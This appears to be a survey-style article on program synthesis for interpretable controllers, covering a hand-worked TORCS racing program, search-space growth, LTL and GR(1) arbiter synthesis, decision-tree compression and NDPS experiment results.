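# Synthesised programs as interpretable controllers: what readable decision logic offers and where program size defeats it

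## What a synthesised controller is and why people want to read one

A controller is a rule that determines what a system does next from what the system observes. A thermostat contains a very small one, which switches the heating on if the room is colder than the set temperature. Robots, vehicles and computer game characters need larger ones, and engineers write many of these by hand. A computer can also learn a controller by trial and error. Today the result is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on many numerical weights that mean nothing to a reader individually. Program synthesis is a third method, in which a computer searches for a short program of the kind an engineer might have written.

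### States, actions and rewards

Most research on learned controllers belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from the results of its own actions. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) defines the standard terms. A state is a list of features describing the situation at one moment, such as a car's position and speed. An action is a choice available to the controller, such as how hard to press the accelerator. After each action, the environment moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number that scores the immediate outcome. The controller, or policy, maps states to actions, and the goal of learning is to find the policy that collects the most reward over time. Often the system receives only part of the state, called an observation.

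A slightly wider definition comes from Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, an early and much-used example of synthesised controllers. Their policy takes in the whole history of observations and actions so far, so it can respond to a reading that is rising as well as to one that is high. They write the value of a policy π as

R(π) = E[ Σ γⁱ Rᵢ ],

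where Rᵢ is the reward at step i, E stands for the average over chance events, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Program synthesis is older and broader than its use for controllers. In *Program Synthesis*, Gulwani, Polozov and Singh define it as automatically finding a program that satisfies what a user wants. They identify two persistent difficulties: users express what they want ambiguously, and the number of possible programs is enormous. In *Dimensions in Program Synthesis*, Gulwani describes three choices in designing any such system: how users express what they want, which programs the search may consider, and how it searches.

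The second of Gulwani's choices, which programs to search, largely determines what a reader will later have to read. Designers usually restrict the search to a domain-specific language, a small programming language made for one kind of task. Gumin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search*, built one for game characters that move through continuous space. Its programs can measure how far a ray travels before it hits something, compare distances, and pick the direction that scores best on a formula. The language has no command for planning a route, so every program the search can return steers by what the character senses at that moment.

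A sketch narrows the choice further. For Gumin and colleagues, a sketch is a program with one gap, which the search fills. One of theirs has two nested tests, `empty` and `amAttacker`, and already specifies the actions for every case except the one where the first test succeeds and the second fails. Verma and colleagues use the word for a restricted grammar that allows any number of if-then-else branches, tests on weighted sums of sensor readings, and, at the end of each branch, a standard engineering formula whose numbers are still unknown. In both cases a person supplies the program's shape and the computer fills in the rest, so the result is readable partly because of the person's choices. Verma and colleagues likewise say that the language and the sketch together characterise what counts as interpretable.

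### What the search starts from

A synthesiser needs some statement of what the program should do, and the statement can take three forms.

One way to state what a program must do is to write a logical specification. In *SEVerA* (2026), a system that synthesises software agents, the user writes a precondition Φ on inputs and a postcondition Ψ on inputs and outputs. The program f must satisfy Ψ(x, f(x)) for every input x for which Φ(x) holds. For a car, Φ might require the engine reading to be between 0 and 1, and Ψ might require the acceleration command to stay below a limit. Such a specification is unambiguous, but writing a complete one can be as much work as writing the program, and there is no agreed formula for driving well.

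Synthesis can also start from examples. The user gives inputs with the right outputs, and the search looks for a program that reproduces them. For a controller, each example pairs a situation with an action, and the examples can come from a neural teacher, a trained network that the program should imitate. Verma and colleagues score a candidate program e by summing the distance between its action e(h) and the teacher's action over a set of recorded histories h. Control adds a complication because a controller's actions determine which situations it meets next. A program that drifts from the teacher's path soon needs examples of situations that the teacher never met in its own driving.

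The last form is a reward, which defines success but not how to achieve it. In the work of Gumin and colleagues, the designer provides a scoring rule and a simulator, and the system searches for a compact program that scores well. In one of their games, a mouse collects cheese, and a button makes more cheese appear. The search found a program that keeps the mouse at the button until the map is full, then sends it to collect the cheese. The designers had not thought of this strategy, but they could see it in the program.

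Many methods mix these forms. Verma and colleagues want high reward but use a teacher to guide the search, so Saulières lists their work under surrogate models, which are readable models that copy an opaque policy, rather than under policies that are readable from the start. The label matters because a surrogate may only describe a network that still drives the car, and then a correct reading of the program may be wrong about the car. Verma and colleagues replace the network with the program, so readers see the controller itself, even though a teacher guided the search for it.

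### Tracing, verifying, refining

Arguments for such programs usually start with what people cannot do with a network. Gumin and colleagues take the standpoint of a game designer, who cannot easily find out why a neural character made a decision, change one local rule, or keep a recognisable style after the game changes. Verma (2021), in *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, the doctoral thesis that grew out of the racing work, adds that networks are hard to audit and debug, and often too large for automated reasoning tools. These complaints imply that programs should offer three separate benefits, each with different requirements.

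To trace a decision, a reader takes the sensor values at one moment and follows the program to the resulting action and the reasons for it. The inputs must mean something to the reader, and the path the program takes for those values must have few enough steps to follow. The reader can skip everything off that path, but needs some grasp of the notation and patience for the arithmetic.

Verifying a property means proving that it holds for every allowed input. The program needs an exact meaning and operations that a proof tool can handle. The reader doesn't need to understand the program, but someone has to state the property formally and judge whether it is useful. For example, Verma and colleagues proved bounds on their racing program's output but noted that the bounds were not very useful in a simulator that clips the output anyway.

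Editing the program to refine its behaviour is the most demanding task for a person. The editor has to find the line responsible for the fault, change it, and foresee what else the change affects. This is much easier if the program's parts are separate, so that editing one branch doesn't affect cases in other branches. The editor must also write the language, which is harder than reading it, and consider every situation that reaches the edited line, whereas tracing involves only one.

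A program can offer one of the expected benefits without the others. A proof tool may be able to verify a program that no one would read to the end, and someone may easily trace individual decisions through a program they would be afraid to change.

### Simulatability

The usual test of whether a reader can understand a model is simulatability, a term from *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016). Lipton suggests that a model is transparent in the strictest sense if a person can contemplate all of it at once. To fully understand the model, the person should be able to take its inputs and parameters and work through every calculation that leads to the output in reasonable time.

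He also noticed that simulatability may be two things, one depending on a program's total size and the other on the work each decision takes. A decision tree, a program of nested if-then-else tests that ends in an action, can be very large while each decision stays short. A full tree ten tests deep has 1,023 tests and 1,024 endings, which is too many to hold in mind, but any one case passes through only ten tests, which is manageable. Tracing a decision needs the second kind of simulatability, while editing the tree depends much more on the first.

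Lipton draws from this an objection that applies to readable controllers in general. Because human attention is limited, no type of model is interpretable merely by being of that type. Deep trees and unwieldy rule lists could be less transparent than a fairly compact neural network. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a widely cited survey, likewise argues that a rule system with too many rules is not simulatable, while a single perceptron, the simplest neural network, is. On this view, knowing that a controller is a program tells a reader very little about whether it is interpretable without knowing which program it is.

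Lipton admits that *reasonable time* is a subjective standard. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) reports that no fixed protocol for measuring simulatability exists. It counted people's correct answers to multiple-choice questions about a formula's output, while earlier work had recorded how far people's estimates fell from a linear model's true output. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) ties simulatability to the mental load of tracing a decision path. Lipton was writing about models that make one prediction at a time. Controllers are harder to simulate in one respect, because each step changes the situation for the next. Most games in Gumin and colleagues' benchmark last a minute, or 3,600 steps, so somebody who can work out any single step by hand still cannot foresee the whole game.

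Lipton distinguishes simulatability from decomposability, which requires each input, parameter and calculation to have its own intuitive explanation. A short program with easy arithmetic can be simulatable without being decomposable if its constants have no such explanation.

Papers that synthesise controllers do not always test this. Verma and colleagues call interpretability a qualitative metric that experiments cannot easily demonstrate, and base their claim to it on their programs being compact and readable by construction. *DiPRL* (2026), which learns programs built from if-else branches, says it is important to check whether these programs improve interpretability, but leaves the study with people to future work.

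### A racing program worked by hand

The acceleration program that Verma and colleagues print is small enough to try. It controls a car in TORCS, an open-source racing simulator. A search that imitated a neural driver found it, and a car that used it could finish a race, though more slowly than the network. The program chooses between two PID controllers. A PID controller is a standard engineering formula that steers a quantity towards a target by adding three terms: one for the present gap, one for the gap accumulated over recent time, and one for the rate of change. In the original listing the formula appears twice, once per branch, and only the target differs. With the branches merged it comes to this:

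```
if TrackPos is between -0.001 and 0.001:  target = 0.44
otherwise:                               target = 0.40

acceleration = 3.97  × (target − latest RPM)
             + 0.01  × (sum of target − RPM over the last five readings)
             + 48.79 × (previous RPM − latest RPM)
```

RPM is the engine speed, which Verma and colleagues assume to lie between 0 and 1. TrackPos is the car's position across the track, which is 0 on the centre line and 1 or −1 at the edges, according to the software manual, *Simulated Car Racing Championship* (Loiacono, Cardamone and Lanzi, 2013).

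Suppose the car is on the centre line and the last five engine readings were all 0.40. The gap to the target is 0.04, so the first term is 3.97 × 0.04 = 0.1588. The five gaps add up to 0.20, which contributes 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.002. The readings haven't changed, so the rate term is zero and the output is about 0.161, a command to accelerate gently. If the readings were instead 0.39 four times and then 0.40, the gap would still be 0.04, but the rate term would be 48.79 × (−0.01) = −0.4879. This outweighs the other two terms and brings the output to about −0.327. The table adds the same two cases for a car away from the centre. Its figures are calculated from the printed constants, not measured in a race.

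| Position | Last five RPM readings | Gap term | Sum term | Rate term | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 0.40 throughout | 0.1588 | 0.0020 | 0 | 0.1608 |
| Centre | 0.39 four times, then 0.40 | 0.1588 | 0.0024 | −0.4879 | −0.3267 |
| Off centre | 0.40 throughout | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Off centre | 0.39 four times, then 0.40 | 0 | 0.0004 | −0.4879 | −0.4875 |

Even this much work shows that the program uses only two of the 29 sensors whose histories it receives. It reads neither the car's angle to the track nor the distance to the track's edge, although Loiacono and colleagues describe sensors for both. The steering program that goes with it reads only TrackPos, so the complete driver uses two sensors and cannot directly sense a bend ahead.

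The first branch also applies only in a narrow band. On a track ten metres wide, 0.001 of the half-width is five millimetres to either side of the centre line. A reader would suspect that a moving car is seldom inside this band, but only a run in the simulator can show how often it is. In the table, the two branches differ by 0.1608 for the same engine readings, and the algebra confirms that they always do. So the if-then-else only adds about 0.16 to the output while the car is in the band.

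The rate term deserves the most attention. With a latest reading of 0.40 on the centre line, a rise of only about 0.0033 in one step cancels the push to accelerate. Verma's thesis describes a similar program, with the same structure and slightly different constants, as accelerating if the car is aligned with the track's axis and slowing down otherwise. That conveys the gist but would mislead as a guide to the 2018 program. In the second row of the table, the car is on the axis but the output is negative, while five steady readings of 0.35 off the axis give about +0.20. A car on the centre line can also be pointing at the wall, since TrackPos measures position, not direction.

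A reader who wanted the car to be more cautious away from the centre could change the second target from 0.40 to 0.35, which lowers the output by about 0.20 in every off-centre case and leaves the centre band unchanged. A reader who thought the band too narrow could replace 0.001 with 0.1, or delete the test and keep a single target. These edits are small and their immediate effect is easy to calculate, but their effect on a lap is hard to predict. The reader also needs to know the simulator to work out what the pedal does, because the simulator first clips the output to a permitted range. Nor can the reader learn from the program why the rate weight is 48.79 and not 30, since an optimiser chose it. In Lipton's terms, the program is simulatable but only partly decomposable.

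Each decision took two comparisons and about fifteen steps of arithmetic, for a program with only one test. A larger program might present several difficulties. Length is the obvious candidate, since a reader has to find the relevant part and keep the rest in mind, and some search methods pad their programs with code that does nothing. Applying a program to a case can take a lot of mental work even when the text is short, as the five-reading sum shows on a small scale. Notation may also matter. Verma's thesis writes each branch of the sibling program as one call to a ready-made PID controller, which is brief for an engineer but meaningless to anyone who doesn't know the term. The program may also be hard to find, because the number of candidates can grow so fast with their size that a search may never reach the one a reader would have liked.

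## What theory says about search cost and program size

Karel is a small programming language for steering a robot around a grid of square cells that contain walls and markers. *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses a version with five actions, which are to move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up. There are therefore 5¹⁰ possible plans of ten actions, or about 9.8 million, and 5²⁰ possible plans of twenty actions, or about 9.5 × 10¹³. A computer that tests 1,000 plans a second would take under three hours to test all the ten-action plans, but about 3,000 years to test all the twenty-action plans. A machine a thousand times as fast could handle plans only about four actions longer in the same time.

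### How synthesisers shrink the search

A program can describe a long behaviour in a short text, so nobody searches for controllers as plain sequences of actions. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (Rajabpour, Aghakasiri et al., 2025) prints the full Karel grammar, which combines the five actions with `if`, `ifelse`, `while`, `repeat` and five perceptions, such as whether the cell ahead is clear. Each perception can be negated with `not`, which gives ten conditions, so there are only 10 × 5 = 50 loops that repeat one action while one condition holds. One of these loops, "while the front is clear, move", takes the robot down a corridor of any length. Written as a plain sequence, 99 steps down a corridor would be one of about 10⁶⁹ candidates.

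A grammar shortens the search if the regularity in the task matches a construct in the language, because a short program can then express it. If the robot has to act on something the language has no perception for, that short program doesn't exist and the search has to cover longer ones. Even with a grammar, the number of programs grows exponentially with length, since every added statement multiplies the possibilities.

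A sketch can cut the number of candidates much further. If the person who writes it supplies 17 of the 20 actions in a plan, 5³ = 125 candidates remain, and the same computer tests them in an eighth of a second. However, the person must be right about the 17. If the best program does not fit the sketch, the search returns the best one that does, and the result does not show that a better program exists.

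Numerical constants need separate treatment. The racing program in the previous section contains nine: a target and three weights in each branch, plus the width of the centre band. With only ten candidate values for each, there are a billion combinations for this program shape alone. According to Rajabpour and colleagues, the method behind that program enumerates program shapes by brute force, then uses a numerical optimiser to choose the constants that best match a neural teacher's actions. This assumes that closely matching the teacher's recorded actions is a reasonable guide to good driving.

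Synthesisers can also discard duplicates. Trivedi and colleagues point out that `repeat (2): move` and `move move` are different texts with the same behaviour. Similarly, a left turn straight after a right turn only uses up time. Removing every twenty-action plan in which one turn immediately undoes another leaves about 2.3 × 10¹³ plans, which would take some 740 years to search instead of 3,000. Each extra action still multiplies the count by about 4.6, compared with 5 without the removal.

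A more thorough way to prune is to run all candidates on a few sample situations and keep one from each group that behaves the same. This is safe only if the samples reveal the differences that matter. For example, two driving programs may behave identically on every straight road in the sample but differently on a bend.

Trivedi and colleagues search a space of numerical codes instead of searching program text directly. They first train a network on randomly generated programs so that programs with similar behaviour have nearby codes. These random programs average 17.9 tokens (keywords, names and brackets) and never exceed 44, so the method assumes that tasks have short solutions. If a task's shortest solution is much longer than 44 tokens, the network has not learned to write it.

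### From a formula to a controller

A computer can derive a controller from a logical specification without testing candidates one at a time. The standard example is an arbiter, a device that controls which of several clients may use a shared resource. *Synthesis of Designs* (Pnueli, 2006) uses an arbiter with two clients, where signals r1 and r2 are the requests and g1 and g2 are the grants.

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, extends ordinary logic with operators for time. G means "always", F means "eventually" and X means "at the next step". How well people read this notation is a separate matter, which experimenters have studied. A first specification for the arbiter might be:

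```
G not (g1 and g2)      never two grants at once
G (r1 -> F g1)         after a request, client 1 eventually gets a grant
G (r2 -> F g2)         the same for client 2
G (g1 -> r1)           no grant to client 1 unless it is asking
G (g2 -> r2)           the same for client 2
```

The synthesis method treats this as a game between the arbiter and its environment. At every step the environment chooses the requests, then the arbiter chooses the grants. The arbiter wins if the endless sequence of moves satisfies the formula. A strategy that wins against every behaviour of the environment is a correct controller.

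The environment wins for this specification. Both clients make a request at the first step, and the arbiter can serve only one of them, say client 1. Neither client makes another request after that. The arbiter must eventually give client 2 a grant, but it is not allowed to give one to a client that isn't requesting it. The formula isn't contradictory, since it holds if neither client ever makes a request, but no program meets the specification.

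Researchers took time to distinguish a formula that can be true from one that a controller can enforce. Pnueli says that Wolper and Emerson each concluded around 1981 that a program exists whenever the formula is satisfiable, meaning that some sequence of events makes it true. The arbiter specification would pass that test. The older game approach, which goes back to Büchi and Landweber, treats the requests as an opponent's moves, so the controller cannot rely on convenient ones.

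The specification must assume that each client keeps requesting until it receives its grant. For client 1, this is G ((r1 and not g1) -> X r1) in LTL, and likewise for client 2. A synthesiser then proceeds in four steps.

1. It translates the formula into an automaton, a machine that follows the game step by step and keeps track of open obligations. Here two bits are enough, one for each client with a request outstanding.
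2. It combines the automaton with the possible moves into a graph whose nodes are the positions of the game.
3. It works backwards to find the positions from which the arbiter can win. It starts with the positions where client 1 has no request outstanding, then adds every position from which the arbiter can force the game into that set, whatever the environment does. It repeats this until nothing new joins the set, does the same for client 2, and discards positions from which the arbiter cannot keep meeting both goals forever.
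4. It picks one winning move for each remaining position. If the starting position has dropped out, the computation has proved that no controller exists.

One winning strategy for the repaired specification is short enough to write down:

```
if neither client asks:   grant nobody
if one client asks:       grant that client
if both ask:              grant the one that did not get the last grant
```

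A person would probably write this program straight away. The synthesiser produces a move for each position of the graph, and it is not designed to detect when one English sentence covers several of them.

The work in step 1 can grow very quickly with the size of the formula. Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner gave the general method for LTL in 1989. Godhal, Chatterjee and Henzinger explain in *Synthesis of AMBA AHB from Formal Specification* (2010) that it converts the formula into one kind of automaton and then into a deterministic one. This translation may take doubly exponential effort in the size of the formula, meaning it grows like 2 to the power 2ⁿ. For n = 5 that is about 4.3 billion, and for n = 6 about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, because adding one to n squares the total. Pnueli and Rosner also showed that the problem is complete for doubly exponential time, so no algorithm can avoid such growth on the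 worst formulas.

This bound describes the worst formulas, and the two-client arbiter is far from the worst case. Still, Godhal and colleagues report that the bound gave the approach a reputation as hopeless and discouraged engineers from trying it.

The way out was to restrict the formulas. Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues (2012), in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) designs*, describe a class with the name GR(1), short for general reactivity of rank 1, whose winning condition has the form

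(GF p₁ ∧ … ∧ GF pₘ) → (GF q₁ ∧ … ∧ GF qₙ).

GF p means that p is true infinitely often. So if the environment makes each p true infinitely often, the system must do the same for each q. Rules about the starting position and single steps can accompany this condition. To put the requirement "after a request, client 1 eventually gets a grant" into this form, a designer can add a monitor, an extra bit that switches on when a request is waiting and off when the grant arrives. The requirement then becomes "the bit is off infinitely often".

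For GR(1), Godhal and colleagues give the complexity as N³, where N is the number of states. Bloem and colleagues give it as quadratic, but they count symbolic steps, each of which handles a whole set of states at once. Both figures are far below a double exponential, but one exponential remains because N doubles with every yes/no signal and every monitor. Ten more signals mean about a thousand times as many states.

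### The bus arbiter

The best-known test of this approach is an arbiter for a real bus, the AHB, which carries data between processors and memory. The AHB is the high-performance bus in AMBA, a set of standards from the chip designer ARM for connecting the parts of a microchip. Several devices, called masters, may want the bus at once, and the arbiter must admit one at a time. *Parameterized Synthesis Case Study* (2014) notes that the standard does not specify the exact order of service. The synthesiser has to find a protocol that keeps masters from colliding and leaves none waiting forever. Masters can also lock the bus, or request transfers of one step, four steps or unspecified length.

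Bloem and colleagues call the arbiter a realistic industrial specification of modest size. Each master adds at least three signals: a request, a lock request and a grant. So each additional master multiplies the possible signal combinations by at least eight, before any rule excludes some of them. Going from two masters to ten multiplies them by at least 8⁸, or nearly 17 million.

The size of a synthesised circuit depends heavily on how its specification is written. Godhal and colleagues rewrote an earlier specification and reported order-of-magnitude reductions in both synthesis time and the number of logic gates, although their version had more assumptions (nine instead of four) and more guarantees (twelve instead of eleven). The gain came from describing the environment more completely. They added a signal for the type of the current transfer, which the earlier specification had ignored,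 and two of the old helper variables became unnecessary.

That result makes it harder to say how large a program a task requires. Two correct arbiters for the same bus differed in gate count by roughly a factor of ten because of choices in the specification, so a large circuit may reflect a clumsy specification more than a hard task. The comparison is imperfect because the rewritten specification also changed what the arbiter may assume about a master's lock signal. Godhal and colleagues also left out some optional features of the standard, such as splitting transfers, to keep the specification manageable.

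Much of the difficulty in reading such circuits comes from the last stage of the process. In many situations the solved game allows several winning outputs, and some situations can never arise while the environment keeps to the assumptions. The tool takes the output signals one at a time and works out where each must be 1, where it must be 0 and where either will do. It uses this freedom to make the formula compact, and a logic optimiser then rearranges the gates. A human designer would use the same freedom to follow a policy, such as serving clients in turn, and would probably name a variable after it.

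Generated designs consequently tend to lack the structure of hand-written ones. Kress-Gazit and Torfah (2019), in *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems*, observe that developers still prefer to write code by hand, even though synthesised code is correct by construction. They report a common complaint that the synthesised result doesn't always give a clear picture.

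### Compressing controllers into trees and state machines

A solved game can also be the starting point for a readable program. In its simplest form, a controller from a game is a table that lists the permitted actions for each state. The tool dtControl, which Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues presented in 2020, turns such tables into decision trees.

Suppose a heating controller's table lists the permitted actions for 1,000 temperature readings. Below 18 degrees the heating must be on, above 22 degrees it must be off, and in between either is safe. A decision tree that reproduces the table exactly needs two tests, but a tree that may pick either action between 18 and 22 degrees needs only one, such as "if below 20, switch on". The smaller tree picks a permitted action for every row, so any guarantee that covers all the permitted choices still holds.

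Ashok and colleagues tried several tree-learning methods on ten controllers from formal synthesis. When the method could choose among the permitted actions while building the tree, it reduced five of the controllers to trees with fewer than ten decision nodes, which a reader can take in at a glance. The other five needed larger trees, so how well this works depends on the controller.

In 1976 Hyafil and Rivest proved that building the decision tree that identifies an object with the fewest tests on average is NP-complete. Finding the tree with the fewest nodes for a given table is hard in the same sense. No known algorithm solves NP-complete problems quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Practical tools therefore build trees greedily, choosing at each step the test that best separates the actions, and they can miss a small tree. For the rule "act if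 exactly one of the two switches is on", neither switch alone helps predict the action, so an irrelevant third input can look just as useful as a first test.

Some simple rules have no small decision tree. One example is "act if an odd number of ten switches are on". Changing any one switch changes the answer, so every path through the tree must test all ten, and the whole tree needs 1,023 tests. A program with a counter and a loop expresses the same rule in a few lines, so the tree's size comes from the notation rather than the difficulty of the decision.

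A state machine controller is always in one of several modes, each with its own action, and it switches modes when its inputs meet certain conditions. Rajabpour and colleagues describe one for leaving a parking space. The car drives forward to the left until it is too close to the car in front, backs up to the right, and repeats this until it is clear. The controller needs only a handful of modes, and each condition compares one measurement with a threshold.

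A state machine with n modes can have up to n(n − 1) transitions between different modes, which is 12 for four modes and 380 for twenty. Trivedi and colleagues cite this quadratic growth as a reason why state machines scale poorly to complex behaviour. The search space grows faster still, because any subset of these transitions may be present. Twenty modes allow about 10¹¹⁴ sets of transitions, even before conditions are chosen. A reader tracing one decision in a twenty-mode machine needs to consider only the transitions out of the current mode, of which there are at most 19. Someone editing a mode also has to check which other modes lead into it.

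The number of modes can also become unmanageable. Suppose a bus arbiter must serve its clients in order of arrival. During one long transfer, ten clients can line up in 10! = 3,628,800 different orders. A state machine needs a separate mode for each order, because each leads to a different sequence of grants. A program with a queue needs two instructions, one to add new requests at the back and one to serve the request at the front.

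### A neural network rewritten as a tree

These examples fit Lipton's objection that no model is readable just because of its type. A theorem in *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (Orfanos and Lelis, 2023) strengthens the objection by showing that a large class of ordinary neural networks can be rewritten exactly as decision trees with oblique conditions, which test weighted sums of the inputs.

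These networks consist of ReLU units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise, so it works as an if-then-else. Once we know which units are on and which are off, the network only multiplies by constants and adds, so its output is a weighted sum of the original inputs. The tree tests the units one after another. Each path corresponds to one on/off pattern and ends with the weighted sum for that pattern.

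Orfanos and Lelis work through a network with inputs x₁ and x₂ and three units. For x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = −0.5, the first two units are off. The third is on, with the value

x₁ − 0.1x₂ + 1.2 = 1.75.

The network multiplies this by 1.2 and adds 1.4, which gives 3.5. In the tree, the same inputs lead through three tests to an ending with the formula

1.2x₁ − 0.12x₂ + 2.84,

which also gives 3.5. It is the same calculation after multiplying out the brackets.

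A network with k units can have up to 2ᵏ on/off patterns, so the tree can have up to 2ᵏ paths. Geometry sometimes lowers this limit. In the example, each of the three units divides the input plane with a straight line, and three lines cut a plane into at most seven pieces, so at least one of the eight patterns never occurs. For a single layer of 32 units with two inputs, the limit is 529 patterns. With many inputs or several layers, the count can be far higher. The 2ᵏ limit for 32 units is about 4.3 billion.

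Every ReLU network has an exact equivalent made of if-then-else tests, so that form alone does not make a controller readable. Rewriting a network this way barely reduces the computation needed to run it. In the example, a person working by hand does nine multiplications to run the network and eight to follow the tree. The full tree is also much longer than the network when written out.

Rewriting a very small network as a tree does expose something useful, since each ending shows how the output depends on the inputs in that region. Orfanos and Lelis show this with a standard exercise in which a weak car has to swing back and forth to get out of a valley. They trained a network with a single hidden unit and converted it into a program with one test. The car's speed outweighs everything else in the test, so they simplified the program by hand to "if the car is moving left, accelerate left;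 otherwise accelerate right". The simplified version scored 92.2 and the original 92.8, where 90 counts as solving the task. Most people would call the simplified program readable, and it is the same kind of oblique tree as the ones with billions of paths.

Orfanos and Lelis ran larger networks, with 32 units, on eight control tasks and counted the patterns that occurred over 100 episodes. Depending on the task, they found between about 190 and about 5,000 of the 4.3 billion possible patterns. Cutting the unused paths makes the tree far smaller, but the cut tree no longer matches the network in situations that the 100 episodes missed. Even a tree with 190 endings is a lot to read, because each ending has its own weighted sum for every action. Training can push many weights to zero, which shortens the tests, but this works well only for networks with one hidden layer. Orfanos and Lelis assumed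 that people can understand their trees, as they say earlier work had done, and did not test it.

### When a short program exists

Most controllers have no short program, because there are far more controllers than short programs. A controller with ten yes/no sensors and two actions chooses an action for each of 1,024 combinations of sensor readings, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ such controllers. There are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs shorter than 1,000 bits, which is about 125 characters of text. So in any given language, fewer than one in 16 million of these controllers has a program that short.

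However, the controllers people want are not a random sample. Corridors, queues and racing tracks have regularities that a suitable language can exploit. The useful theoretical results therefore concern particular classes of task. Shabadi, Fijalkow and Matricon (2025), in *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning: Navigating Gridworlds*, distinguish expressivity results, which prove that a language contains an optimal program for every task in the class, from succinctness results, which bound how long that program has to be.

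Expressivity is easy to achieve, but it doesn't make a controller readable. For the standard mathematical model of a decision task in which the controller sees the full state, there is always an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. But this policy may be a table with a row for every state, which is no help to a reader. Neural networks can likewise approximate practically any controller, but that doesn't mean anyone can follow them.

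Whether a language has a short program for a task also depends on what the controller can observe. Rajabpour and colleagues give the example of a robot on a staircase that senses only the neighbouring cells. It can get identical readings on the way up and on the way down, so no rule that uses only the current reading can choose correctly in both cases. Adding the robot's last action to its input removes the ambiguity. They note that the same addition would let a plain decision tree express the back-and-forth of the parking manoeuvre without a loop.

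Shabadi and colleagues prove both expressivity and succinctness for a class of navigation tasks. The world is a flat square divided into polygonal regions. In each region the traveller may move only in certain directions, for instance right and up, and the goal is to reach a target region in as few moves as possible. A program is a series of blocks, each saying "follow these instructions until you reach this edge". Each instruction applies to one line segment and lists the next segments to aim for in order of preference.

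Loops are essential here. A simpler language that gives each region one fixed direction fails, because the shortest route may cross the same region twice in different directions. In one example with five regions, the route spirals inwards to a target in the middle. Its program has a single loop and takes eleven lines, however many times the route goes round.

For any world in the class that has a route to the target, they show that an optimal program exists whose size grows at most with the fourth power of the number of regions. The proof bounds the number of blocks by the number of edges, which is at most R² for R regions, and allows at most 12m instructions in the m-th block. Adding these up gives

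12 + 24 + … + 12R² = 6R²(R² + 1).

For five regions this comes to 3,900 instructions, although eleven lines were enough for the spiral. For twenty regions it is 962,400. The theorem rules out exponential growth, which the earlier arguments about trees could not, but it is far too weak to guarantee that a person could read the program.

The result also rests on assumptions that few real controllers satisfy. The map is known, moves have no random effects, and each program is for one map and one starting point. The count treats the coordinates of each segment as taking constant space, although they can require more digits as the path gets longer. The result is also restricted to two dimensions, and an earlier result shows that in three dimensions no algorithm can always decide whether the target is reachable. Shabadi and colleagues leave open whether much smaller programs would be enough if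 the traveller could take a few more moves than necessary.

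## Simulation experiments with programs found by search and imitation

Theory can bound the length of a good program, but engineers still have to find one using a simulator and a reward function. Some researchers train a neural network, then search for a program that imitates it, while others search for or train a program using the reward alone. Nearly all the evidence comes from small simulated environments: a racing simulator, the Karel grid, a car leaving a parking space, and textbook exercises such as balancing a pole on a cart.

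### Copying a neural driver

The racing program worked through earlier came from neurally directed program search (NDPS), a five-step method designed by Verma and colleagues. It searches for a program whose actions are close to those of a competent driver. This is easier than searching by reward, because the reward for a lap adds up the results of every decision in it and can jump when a constant changes slightly, for instance because the car now hits a wall.

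1. Train a neural driver on one track by reinforcement learning, let it drive a lap, and record the sensor readings and its actions.
2. List program templates that the sketch allows, shorter ones first, with the constants left open. Fit the constants by Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of the settings tried so far to choose the next one. Run the programs that come closest to the teacher in the simulator, and keep the one with the highest reward.
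3. Let this program drive a lap. For every situation it reaches, compute what the teacher would have done there, and add the pair to the examples.
4. Remove parts of the program, regrow them by the rules of the sketch, refit the constants, and keep the version closest to the teacher on the enlarged set of examples.
5. Drive another lap with the new version. If the reward has improved, go back to step 3. Otherwise stop and return the previous program.

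Verma and colleagues ran the method on an easy track, CG-Speedway-1, and a harder one, Aalborg. They also ran it with one component removed at a time, and gave each search twelve hours.

| Driver | Lap time, CG-Speedway-1 | Lap time, Aalborg |
|---|---|---|
| Neural teacher | 0:54.27 | 1:49.66 |
| NDPS program | 1:01.56 | 2:38.87 |
| NDPS, no if-then-else allowed | 1:01.60 | 2:45.13 |
| NDPS, no teacher | 2:07.09 | none in 12 hours |
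| NDPS, no added situations (step 3) | none in 12 hours | none in 12 hours |
| NDPS, no sketch | none in 12 hours | none in 12 hours |

The program took 13% longer per lap than its teacher on the easy track and 45% longer on the hard one. Without a sketch, the search never found a good program because good programs are so rare among the candidates. Without step 3, the examples don't cover what a program should do when it is about to hit a wall.

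The version without if-then-else best shows how much the readable decision logic contributes. On the easy track it was 0.04 seconds slower, and Verma and colleagues treat differences under one second as meaningless because the starting position alone can cause them. The if-then-else test therefore adds nothing measurable there, and practically all the driving skill lies in two tuned PID formulas, one for the steering and one for the accelerator. On the hard track, the test saves about six seconds a lap. The search could have used up to five nested tests, but the acceleration programs that Verma and colleagues printed have a single two-sided check on the car's position.

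The programs also steered more smoothly than the networks. The standard deviation of the steering commands over a race was 0.13 for the program and 0.60 for the network on the easy track, and 0.25 and 0.90 on the hard one. Verma and colleagues then made the two sensors used by the program fail at random half of the time. On the easy track, the network crashed after 21 metres and the program after 1,976.

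On simpler tasks, the programs scored lower than the networks they imitated. The best NDPS program for balancing a pole scored 183, short of the 195 that counts as solving the task, while the network scored 198. The program for driving an underpowered car out of a valley scored −108, just above the solving threshold of −110, while the network scored −85.

### Weighting costly mistakes

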